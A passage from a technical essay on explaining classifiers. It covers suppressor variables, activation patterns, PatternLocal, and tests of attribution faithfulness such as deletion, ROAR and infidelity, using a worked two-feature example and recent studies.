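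where they measure influence by mutual information and λ sets the balance. In their introductory illustration, the classifier detects colour, α learns to control the colour of an object and β its shape. A user sees what the classifier responds to by varying α and looking at the generated images.

The generative model keeps the images realistic. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a loan applicant, who can't use advice to have made a negative number of late payments. But the model describes the overall distribution of inputs, P(x), rather than a separate distribution for each class. One of their principles is that the explanation should be based on the classifier's output, not the true classes. In their analysis of a simple linear classifier, the best single factor points in the direction of the classifier's coefficients, so the explanation describes the posterior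 function.

The distinction between tool and target is less sharp than it looks, because P(x) is what turns a posterior into class likelihoods. An inpainting method that averages probabilities and reports a difference in log-odds approximates the conditional evidence of the missing region, even if its designers did not intend it to. This does not hold if the method reports a difference in probabilities instead.

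### Classifiers that are themselves generative

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend weight of evidence especially for generative classifiers, which need no separate density model. In the original example, normal discriminant analysis and logistic regression both produce f, so LIME and SHAP explain them identically, given the same background data. The evidence of 1.6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ can be computed from the densities fitted in the discriminant analysis, but not from the logistic regression alone.

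Whether this counts in favour of evidence depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know what the discriminant analysis has learned about each class should look at its densities. But if they want to know why it rejected an application, they may object to an explanation that depends on anything besides the model's decisions, because a logistic regression that always makes the same decisions would also have rejected it.

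Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from pictures, have made generative classifiers practical for images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a classifier that adds random noise to an image, has the network remove it once for each class label, and repeats this with different noise. It then chooses the label with the lowest average error, as a proxy for the highest class likelihood. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes that the computation generative classifiers need grows in proportion to the number of classes, and that they commonly assume equal priors. With two equally likely classes, a user then has no prior to set aside.

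*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) derives explanations from such a classifier. The model redraws the patient's image under another diagnosis, and a difference map shows what changed. In one example, a melanoma changes colour and intensity to resemble healthy skin. In another, the signs of disease in a chest X-ray become weaker in both lungs. These explanations are generative because they show the model's version of a healthy patient. They don't measure how much each change contributed to the diagnosis, and the model may redraw details that had little effect on the diagnosis.

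A numerical explanation is also possible in principle. The denoising error is a sum over pixels, so the difference in error between two diagnoses can be divided among the pixels without any removal rule or order of features. Each pixel's share would be only loosely related to evidence, because the error is an approximation to the likelihood and the error at one pixel depends on the whole noisy image.

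The class likelihoods inside a classifier can also be wrong about the world. Noé and colleagues call the log ratio of a model's class likelihoods calibrated if it is self-consistent among real cases, so that a log ratio of 2, for example, is e² times as probable in class 1 as in class 0. If the log ratios are normally distributed in class 1, their variance there must be twice their mean. In the original example, f has a class-1 mean of 2.0 and a variance of 4.0, so it passes this test. A naive Bayes classifier that received the x₁ reading twice and treated the copies as independent would count the same evidence twice. Its class-1 mean would be 2.56 and its variance 10.24, so it would fail.

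But the ordinary naive Bayes classifier, which ignores x₂, also passes the calibration check, with a mean of 1.28 and a variance of 2.56, because its output accurately summarises the evidence from x₁ alone. Calibration therefore tests whether the total evidence is right on average across cases given the same total. It can't show that a classifier has used all of its features, or that an explanation has divided the total correctly among them.

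## Features a classifier uses that say nothing about the class alone

In the two-feature example, the suppressor variable x₂ raises the best possible accuracy from about 79% to 84%, although it has the same distribution in both classes. Rewriting the log-odds shows how it helps:

f(x) = 2.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ = 2.5·(x₁ − 0.6·x₂)

The term 0.6·x₂ is the expected noise in x₁ given the second sensor's reading. Subtracting it leaves the class means at 0.8 and −0.8 but reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.8.

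*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical case. A disease raises the level of some marker, and the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. If the normal level is 10 for women and 14 for men, and the disease adds 3, an ill woman has a level of 13 and a healthy man 14, so no single cut-off works for everyone. A classifier that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose everyone correctly. Sex is a suppressor variable here, and a clinician who sees it listed as important may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

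Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that age can play the same role for a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. They also write that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they give no count. Wilming and colleagues consider the size of the problem in practice hard to estimate.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues examined the problem for brain recordings in the 2014 paper *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They contrast a surgeon, who has to know where in the brain a function originates before removing tissue, with a device that lets paralysed patients communicate, which only has to extract the right signal from the recordings. A classifier's weights extract that signal by acting as a filter, which combines the features so that the signal remains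 and the noise cancels.

A filter is a *backward model*, because it goes from the measurements back to the signal. A *forward model* describes how the signal appears in each measurement:

backward: signal = wᵀx

forward: x = a · signal + noise

The vector a is called the *activation pattern*. For a linear classifier with output f(x) = wᵀx, regressing each feature on the output gives

a = Cov(x)·w / Var(f)

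where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the features over all cases. In the two-feature example, x₁ has an overall variance of 1 + 0.8² = 1.64, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Multiplying this matrix by the weights gives

x₁: 1.64 · 2.5 − 0.6 · 1.5 = 3.2

x₂: 0.6 · 2.5 − 1 · 1.5 = 0

The variance of f is 8, so the pattern is (0.4, 0). The log-odds average 2.0 in class 1, and 0.4 · 2.0 = 0.8, which matches the class-1 mean of x₁.

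A feature with the same mean in both classes has a pattern value of exactly zero when the classes are normally distributed with a common covariance matrix Σ. The optimal weights are then Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and the overall covariance matrix is Σ plus a multiple of (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ. The pattern is proportional to the product of the overall covariance matrix and the weights, which is a multiple of μ₁ − μ₀.

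Like the weight of evidence, the pattern depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on f. For the two independent sensors in the previous section, which have the same f, the pattern is (0.29, −0.18).

The zero for x₂ also depends on the classifier. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, note that the pattern removes suppressors completely for linear discriminant analysis without regularisation. The naive Bayes classifier in the example, however, has log-odds of 1.6·x₁ and a pattern of (0.63, 0.23). Its pattern is nonzero for x₂ even though the classifier does not use x₂ and x₂ on its own carries no information about the class. This happens because the pattern measures covariance with the classifier's output, and the naive Bayes output still contains the noise that the two sensors share. The optimal f removes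 that noise, so its output is statistically independent of x₂ even though x₂ appears in its formula.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues extended the pattern to neural networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying a nonlinear function, so they could estimate a separate pattern for each neuron from the training data. Computing the gradient of the output involves working backwards through the network and multiplying by the weights at each layer. PatternNet does the same but uses the patterns instead of the weights.

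PatternAttribution builds on deep Taylor decomposition, which divides a neuron's output among its inputs by comparing them with a reference point. PatternAttribution uses the estimated noise in the input as the reference, so it attributes the output only to the signal. For a single linear neuron, each input's share is the product of its weight, its pattern value and the output.

At (1, 1), the pattern splits the input into a signal of (0.4, 0) and noise of (0.6, 1). PatternAttribution assigns 2.5 · 0.4 · 1.0 = 1.0 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. At (0, 1), the log-odds are −1.5, and it assigns all of this to x₁, although x₁ is average. This makes sense in the forward model because the noise level estimated from the second sensor is 0.6, and the first reading is 0.6 below that.

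For a linear classifier, PatternNet gives the same explanation for every case, and PatternAttribution only rescales its explanation by the output. Wilming and colleagues noticed that both methods' maps for a single image closely matched the average map and barely resembled the image itself.

### Methods that credit suppressors

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark of artificial 8 × 8-pixel images. Each image is the sum of a signal that depends on the class, a distractor of random strength, and correlated noise. The signal is in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and the distractor is in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right corner therefore contains no information about the class on its own, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper-left corner.

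The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored each explanation method by the probability that it ranks a random pixel with signal above a random pixel without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, the pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. So did FIRM (the feature importance ranking measure), which records how much the average output varies with a single feature. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP, run with an option that accounts for correlations, scored in between. The shuffling methods gave much less importance to the lower-left corner, which contained signal without the distractor, than to the upper-right one.

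The benchmark produces this ranking largely because it defines a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class. Wilming and colleagues note that the covariance between each pixel and the class label is enough to find such pixels in these data. A method that did not use the classifier at all could therefore get a top score. The benchmark shows that many popular methods are unreliable for finding features associated with the class, but it does not show that they misdescribe the classifier.

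Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the results of many methods for a two-feature problem with the same structure as the example here. With this example's numbers, and the input (1, 1) where a method needs one, the results for x₂ are:

| Method | Result for x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient, or weights | −1.5 |
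| Partial dependence plot (average output when x₂ is set to each value) | Line with slope −1.5 |
| SHAP, marginal removal | −1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | −1.5 |
| LIME, default bins | −2.8 |
| SHAP, conditional removal | −0.54 |
| Nearest input with log-odds of 0 (counterfactual explanation) | Raises x₂ by 0.18 |
| Permutation importance (accuracy lost by shuffling x₂) | 9 percentage points |
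| M-plot (average output among real cases with each value of x₂) | Flat line at 0 |
| FIRM | 0 |
| Pattern | 0 |
| Shapley values of explained variance, using the full model's weights | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues also show that a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. In their example, the correlation is −0.8 and the variances within each class are 1 for the informative feature and 0.15 for the suppressor. Much of the difference in weight comes from the units. If we measure both features in standard deviations within each class, the suppressor's weight is 0.8 times the informative feature's, and in this two-feature problem the ratio can never exceed 1.

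They credit the zeros in the table to methods that use the statistics of the training data, including correlations, but conditional SHAP also uses the correlations and still gives x₂ a nonzero share. The methods that return zero all consider x₂ alone when relating it to the class or the output, whereas conditional SHAP also counts what x₂ adds once x₁ is known. The weight of evidence shows the same difference, since it is zero for x₂ alone but x₂'s average share over both orders of the chain rule is −0.3.

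### PatternLocal

A nonlinear classifier has different slopes in different places, so it has no single weight vector to turn into a pattern. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also had weaknesses on nonlinear benchmarks with suppressors, according to Gjølbye and colleagues, who propose a method called PatternLocal:

1. Fit a linear model to the classifier around the case of interest, for example with LIME.
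2. Weight the real training cases by how close they are to this case.
3. Compute the linear model's output for the training cases and regress each feature on it.

The result for feature j is

aⱼ = Cov(feature j, linear model's output) / [Var(linear model's output) + λ]

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 2, and λ is a penalty that keeps the estimate stable.

The paper illustrates the method with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent random quantities. The class is the sign of s₁·s₂, so x₃ is only useful for removing d from the other two features. The ideal classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and a smooth version of it has local slopes that satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The slope w₃ is usually not zero, so gradients and LIME assign importance to x₃. But the covariance of x₃ with the output of the linear model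 with these slopes is the variance of d times (w₁ − w₂ + w₃), which is zero.

This derivation uses the covariances of the whole population, but PatternLocal uses those of a neighbourhood. In a very small round neighbourhood, all features vary equally and almost independently, so the covariance matrix only rescales all the weights by about the same factor. In the two-feature example, the score of x₂ would then be about −0.6 times that of x₁. PatternLocal therefore removes a suppressor only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to show the correlations in the data, which limits how local the explanation can be.

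Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of images that contain shapes like Tetris pieces and random noise. Smoothing the noise turns background pixels near the shapes into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on two nonlinear tasks. But for shapes that moved and rotated in smoothed noise, simple edge detectors, which ignore the classifier, did as well or better. In a separate test that gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise, PatternLocal's results stayed stable while those of the other methods got worse, which suggests that its advantage comes from handling suppressors.

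Another experiment used brain scans with artificial lesions, which the classifier had to identify by type. The table shows the average share of each method's attribution that fell outside the lesions, first for the whole map and then for only the parts scoring above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Whole map | Scores above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 96.9% | 82.7% |
| LIME | 97.1% | 97.6% |
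| Plain gradient | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.4% | 53.8% |

The reduction compared with LIME is large for the highest scores and negligible for the whole map. Integrated Gradients did better on both, although its results for the highest scores varied greatly between images. On another measure, which accounts for the attribution's distance from the lesions, PatternLocal was the best of nine methods for the highest scores.

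These conditions favour PatternLocal, because the researchers tuned its settings on images for which they knew the correct regions, and it had more settings to tune than LIME. Someone who explains a real classifier doesn't know the correct regions and has to choose the neighbourhood some other way.

### Association and use

In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that explanations should have the *statistical association property*, which means that any feature given a significant non-zero attribution must be associated with the class. They consider this property necessary for checking models and data, for scientific discovery and for choosing what to change, because people who are told that a feature is important assume it is related to the outcome. A doctor may therefore distrust a good model because it highlights a variable known to be unrelated to the disease.

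The opposing view is that the classifier does use x₂, and an explanation of the classifier should report this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan formalized this view in 2017 as part of their *sensitivity* axiom. If an input and a baseline differ only in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have log-odds of 1.0 and 2.5, so the axiom requires a non-zero attribution for x₂. The association property requires zero, so no method can satisfy both. Haufe and colleagues describe axioms like this one as meaningful sanity checks that don't establish correctness, but any method with their association property would fail this check.

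An explanation that assigns zero to x₂ also cannot account for the difference between these two inputs. PatternAttribution gives (1.0, 0) for one and (2.5, 0) for the other, so it attributes the whole difference to x₁, even though x₁ has the same value in both.

The association property also handles interactions poorly. Suppose a disease occurs in people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant occurs in half of the population, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so the property requires zero importance for both, although together they determine the disease completely. Yet Haufe and colleagues mention discovering unknown interactions between genes as a purpose of explanations. In the three-feature illustration of PatternLocal, x₁ and x₂ are also each independent of the class, so the credit that PatternLocal sensibly gives them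 would count as an error. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in the benchmark paper that nonlinear problems may need a different definition of importance.

Very weak associations are also a difficulty. If the class means of x₂ were 0.01 and −0.01, the optimal weights would be 2.48 and −1.47, almost the same as before. But x₂ would now be associated with the class, so with enough data an attribution of −1.47 would satisfy the property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much importance such a feature should have.

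### Purposes that favour each answer

An engineer who maintains the two sensors needs to know that the classifier uses x₂. If the second sensor broke and always returned 3, the log-odds would be 4.5 lower than with a reading of 0. If the engineer removed the second sensor because its attribution was zero, the predictions would become less accurate. Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses.

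Zero is the better score for such a feature when the goal is to study the class itself, as when a surgeon looks for the origin of a brain function. A large weight could lead the surgeon to a region whose signal is only noise. But a non-zero pattern doesn't prove causation.

An auditor may need both the marginal SHAP value and the pattern. Suppose men and women are equally able, but a hiring test underrates women by 10 points, and a model corrects this by adding 10 points to women's scores. Marginal SHAP would show that the model uses the applicant's sex. The pattern would be zero for sex, because the model's average output is the same for men and women. The SHAP value is relevant if the law forbids any use of sex, but the pattern is more informative if the auditor wants to know whether the model disadvantages women. Removing sex from the model would bring back the test's bias.

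Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of explanation by keeping only the features that are both associated with the class and influential in the model. In the two-feature example, this would keep only x₁ and hide x₂'s correction for noise. Reporting both the weight and the pattern seems better. A weight of −1.5 with a pattern of 0 suggests that x₂ corrects another feature, although the gene variants, which matter only in combination, could produce a similar result.

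### Formal criteria of correctness

Haufe and colleagues also complain more broadly that researchers tend to invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME ought to highlight, so the algorithm's output is the only definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues propose starting with what users need to know and turning it into a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They would improve other qualities, such as robustness, only after those steps.

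One example is *algorithmic recourse*, which tells people how to obtain a different decision from a model. Karimi and colleagues defined it as finding the smallest set of actions that would change the decision, given the causal relationships between the features. Using this definition, they showed that a general solution requires complete knowledge of those relationships, which observational data cannot provide. They then developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

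The case for formal criteria doesn't depend on the association property. "Which features does this model use?" can be a formal problem as much as "Which features are associated with the class?", and Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different notions of a correct explanation. They concede that no proof can show that a formal problem captures what its users wanted to know, so they recommend that specialists from several fields agree on the problem.

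## What tests of faithfulness measure and what they have found

Faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and the model's behaviour, as measured by a stated test. Most tests remove features from the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. A test therefore has to decide what replaces a removed feature, just as an explanation method does. In the two-feature example at (1, 1), where the log-odds are 1.0, the effect of a feature depends on that decision:

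| How the test removes the feature | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to its mean | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Averages it out, given the other feature | 1.0 | −1.08 |
| Retrains the classifier without it | 1.0 | −0.6 |

An explanation can match one row exactly and fail a test based on another row. If the test averages features out, x₂ even has a slightly larger effect than x₁.

A poor score can therefore have two causes. The method may have estimated its own target badly, for example because it used too few samples, or the estimate may be right and the test may measure something other than that target. More computation helps only in the first case.

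### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes features in order of their attributions, starting with the highest, and records the classifier's output after each step. A fast fall in the output counts as a sign of faithfulness. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a fast rise counts as the sign of faithfulness. Samek and colleagues published a deletion test for image classifiers in 2017 and found that layer-wise relevance propagation did better than plain gradients. Petsiuk and colleagues paired deletion with insertion in 2018.

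In the two-feature example, suppose the test replaces features with 0 and records the probability of class 1. Removing x₁ first takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.18 and then to 0.50. Removing x₂ first takes it from 0.73 to 0.92 and then to 0.50. Any explanation that ranks x₁ above x₂ therefore gets a perfect score. The marginal SHAP values (2.5, −1.5), the conditional ones (1.54, −0.54) and the separate weights of evidence (1.6, 0) all do, because the test uses only the order of the features.

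The removal order that scores best depends on the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear models. If the test sets removed features to zero, the best rankings come from methods that estimate contributions, such as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. If it instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the change in output depends on a feature's weight and not on its current value. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are then optimal, but in the example this would be true only if the score counted the size of a change and ignored its direction. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to x₁ raises the log-odds by 1.25 on average and adding it to x₂ lowers them by 0.75. The output therefore falls faster if x₂ is changed first, whereas with zeros the best order starts with x₁.

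They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The tests used over 2,000 photographs and replaced pixels with alternatives such as zeros, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so someone promoting a method could choose a replacement that favours it.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this stability is worrying because it comes from scoring unrealistic images. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, which is unlike anything in the training data. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated on unrealistic images, whereas deletion accumulated 80% of its score on fairly realistic ones. Insertion may therefore mostly reward methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data.

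None of the usual replacements both removed the information in a region and kept the image realistic. For most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class when replacement values filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer, and use its pixels as replacements. This balances the two goals better, but the replacement differs between networks.

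### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Some explanations only name a set of important features, called a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two tests for rationales in text classification. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is how much that probability falls when everything else is deleted, so lower is better.

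When deleted features are replaced with 0 in the two-feature example, the rationale {x₁} has a comprehensiveness of 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.73 − 0.92 = −0.19. Naming both features gives a worse sufficiency of 0, because x₁ supports the prediction more strongly without the correction for noise. Leaving out evidence against the prediction thus improves the sufficiency score, even if the classifier uses that evidence.

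Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats the attributions φ as predictions. It shifts the input by random amounts I and averages the squared error:

E[(φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + … − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the shift, so it treats attributions as slopes. For the log-odds in the example, the slopes (2.5, −1.5) have an infidelity of zero for any shifts. At (3, 1), the marginal SHAP values are (7.5, −1.5). With independent shifts of variance 1, their infidelity is (7.5 − 2.5)² = 25, although they correctly give how far each feature moves the output from its average.

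Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse each other's rankings of explanations. They construct a model with four binary features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compute infidelity from these single removals. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treat the two features with the highest attributions as the rationale.

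| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three tests. These reversals depend on interactions between features, and they occur even though adding a feature never lowers the output. The first feature matters most when the other three are present, but the first two features alone produce an output of only 1. If the model's output were the sum of four contributions, one from each feature, an explanation that reported those contributions would score best on all three tests.

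Shanklin and colleagues argue that no one can settle such conflicts by finding the most accurate test, because the same attribution can be read as a prediction of output changes, a ranking or a choice of important features. They recommend choosing a test that suits how the explanation will be used. For example, American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official guidance accepts a comparison with applicants who just passed or with all applicants, and requires no single method. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo instead compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. These comparisons could give different reasons. But the guidance does require the reasons to describe factors that the lender scored, which rules out citing a feature the model ignores.

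### Retraining after removal

After removing a feature, a fall in accuracy may reflect lost information or merely an unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to tell these apart. On several image datasets, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. A version for tables, which Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, uses, works as follows:

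1. Compute attributions for the training cases and average them to rank the features.
2. Replace the top 5% of features with their means, in both the training and test data.
3. Train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat for the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. A faster fall in accuracy means a better ranking.

Retraining changes the target. In the two-feature example, shuffling x₂ lowers the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points, but retraining without x₂ lowers it by only about 5, because the new classifier stops correcting for noise it can no longer measure. ROAR therefore measures how much of the removed features' information the remaining features cannot replace. Suppose a classifier receives the same sensor reading twice and uses only the first copy. An explanation that identifies the first copy as the one used is right about the classifier, but removing that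 copy and retraining does not lower accuracy, because the new classifier can use the second.

Katakam applied ROAR to five methods on two real datasets and found almost no difference between them. The areas under the accuracy curves were between 0.394 and 0.401 for income data and between 0.374 and 0.383 for credit card data. The curves cover the removal of up to half of the features, so dividing the areas by 0.5 gives average accuracies of 79% to 80% and 75% to 77%. The original models had accuracies of 81.5% and 77.4%. Removing features therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, and the test could barely distinguish the methods. The credit card data are especially unsuitable because about 78% of the cardholders did not default, so a model that always predicts "no default" would match the original accuracy without using any features.

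### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the explanations. They also trained networks on random labels. An explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same heatmaps as before. Picard and colleagues describe the failed methods as depending only on the input image.

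This check is useful because it assumes very little about the target, but for the same reason it cannot help us choose between marginal and conditional SHAP values. Both would change if someone randomised the weights in the two-feature example. An explanation can also fail the check because of how it is displayed. For example, reversing the sign of both weights reverses every decision the classifier makes but leaves a heatmap of absolute gradients unchanged.

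Weight randomisation is less common for tabular data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, left it out of their benchmark because they consider it more useful for deep networks.

### Planted ground truth

Artificial data let researchers know which features produced each label. The suppressor benchmarks in the previous section used such data and defined importance by association with the class, whereas Katakam defines it by the formula that generated the labels. Each of three tasks has 20 features and three classes. The formula gives every class a score based on at most five features, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding noise. The correct attribution for a feature is the absolute value of the score's slope multiplied by the feature's deviation from its mean.

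The table shows the average rank correlation between the planted answers and each method's attributions for a neural network.

| Method | Linear scores | Nonlinear scores | Scores with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

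AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, keeps the part of the gradient along the directions in which the network's output varies most across the training data and filters out the rest. LIME does well on the linear task, where its linear surrogate fits, and badly on the others.

The correlations look low partly because of how the test calculates them. In the linear task, the planted answer is zero for 15 of the 20 features. A method that gives those 15 features values that differ slightly from one another cannot score above 0.76, even if it ranks the other five perfectly. In the nonlinear task, each class score uses only two or three features, which lowers the limit to between 0.52 and 0.62.

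The planted answer also may not describe the network. The labels depend only on which score is highest, so adding the same function to all three scores would change the planted answer but not the data, and no network could learn the difference. The network fitted its noisy training labels perfectly, while its test accuracy on the nonlinear task was 85%, so it probably learned to use some of the irrelevant features. A method that attributes importance to them may therefore describe the network correctly. In the nonlinear task, SHAP put 41% of its total attribution on features with a planted value of zero, compared with 24% for AGOP-IxG. Katakam treats a lower share as better, but filtering out the network's mistakes makes an explanation more accurate about the data and possibly less accurate about the network.

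### Explanations that lean on the output

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that an explanation may rationalise a prediction by crediting features that merely correlate with it. To test for this, the researchers train a model with some features that are pure noise, then make one of these features follow the target at test time. That feature carried no information about the target during training, so a good explanation should not credit it.

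Their inversion score combines two measures, R and F:

inversion score = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

R is the correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in output when that feature is perturbed. F averages the output changes from removing each feature, weighted by the attributions. The altered feature raised the inversion score from 24% to 38% for SHAP applied to a random forest, and from 22% to 40% for LIME. Similar increases appeared for images with an added bright pixel and sentences with an added word. The proposed repair, which shrinks attributions that vary when the input changes slightly, reduced the scores, but for these two cases it didn't reduce the increase that the altered feature caused.

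The two measures, R and F, seem to be poor indicators of a bad explanation. In the two-feature example, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises both its marginal SHAP value and the log-odds by 0.25. The attributions are exactly right, yet the correlation R is 1, the worst possible value. One passage of the paper describes a high R as less inversion, but the score counts it as more. F is 1.0 for the exact attributions (2.5, −1.5) and 2.5 for an explanation that names only x₁, so it gives a better score to the explanation that leaves out x₂.

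The experiment is useful because exact marginal SHAP gives zero credit to a feature that the model ignores entirely. Any credit the added feature receives must come from estimation error or from the model's response to an unfamiliar input. Changing only that feature and measuring whether the output changes would separate the two. Conditional removal would rightly give the feature some credit.

### Estimation errors in a benchmark

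The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues covers 32 datasets and three kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in output. One test correlated the attributions with the output changes after perturbing features. For cases that all the models classified correctly, the averages across groups of models with similar accuracy were:

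- 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation
- 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP
- −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME

Pereira and colleagues point out that ablation and the test rely on similar perturbations, so the test partly checks a calculation against itself. It therefore doesn't establish that ablation is the most faithful method. On a deletion test, the three methods were almost equal, with scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50 in one typical group.

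Some of KernelSHAP's low scores may come from bad estimates. The benchmark used 200 samples per explanation, while the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. With fewer samples than features, the regression cannot determine the Shapley values. Too few samples could also explain why KernelSHAP's attributions changed much more than LIME's after small changes to the input. Repeating the calculation on the same input would show how much of the variation comes from sampling, as with LIME's instability. If the attributions stabilize with more samples but the score stays low, the remaining difference comes from the targets.

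### Disagreement between methods and between models

Krishna and colleagues called attention to the *disagreement problem* in 2022. They applied LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods to the same models and found that the attributions often differed substantially. Practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences. Many of these differences are expected because the methods have different targets, such as slopes and contributions. But two runs of KernelSHAP with the same background cases should agree, so any difference between them is an error.

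Agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy too. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied 116 internal features of GPT-2 that might represent the sentiment of a film review. They trained a small classifier on these features and explained it with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. To measure causal effects, they changed each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. For SHAP, the size of the attribution correlated with the size of this effect at only 0.28, and none of the methods reliably predicted the direction of the effect.

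The attributions could still be correct despite these low correlations. They explained the small classifier, whereas the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, and a correct explanation of one function need not predict a different one.

Different models can also produce different explanations for the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP values for pairs of models that predicted the same label. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Models of the same kind mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. For one criminal defendant, the largest share of the attribution went to prior convictions (38%) with boosted trees and to age (42%) with logistic regression.

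Predicting the same label is a weak condition, though. At (1, 1), the optimal classifier and naive Bayes both predict class 1, but their marginal SHAP values are (2.5, −1.5) and (1.6, 0). Both explanations are right, because the classifiers compute different log-odds. Thackshanaramana argues that the disagreement between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains interactions. This is plausible, since trees can represent interactions that linear models cannot. But the two models then also return different outputs for some inputs, so their SHAP values differ because the models do. The result is a reason for caution about using one model's explanation to learn about the world, or telling a defendant that a factor would be decisive in any accurate assessment.

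### An impossibility theorem

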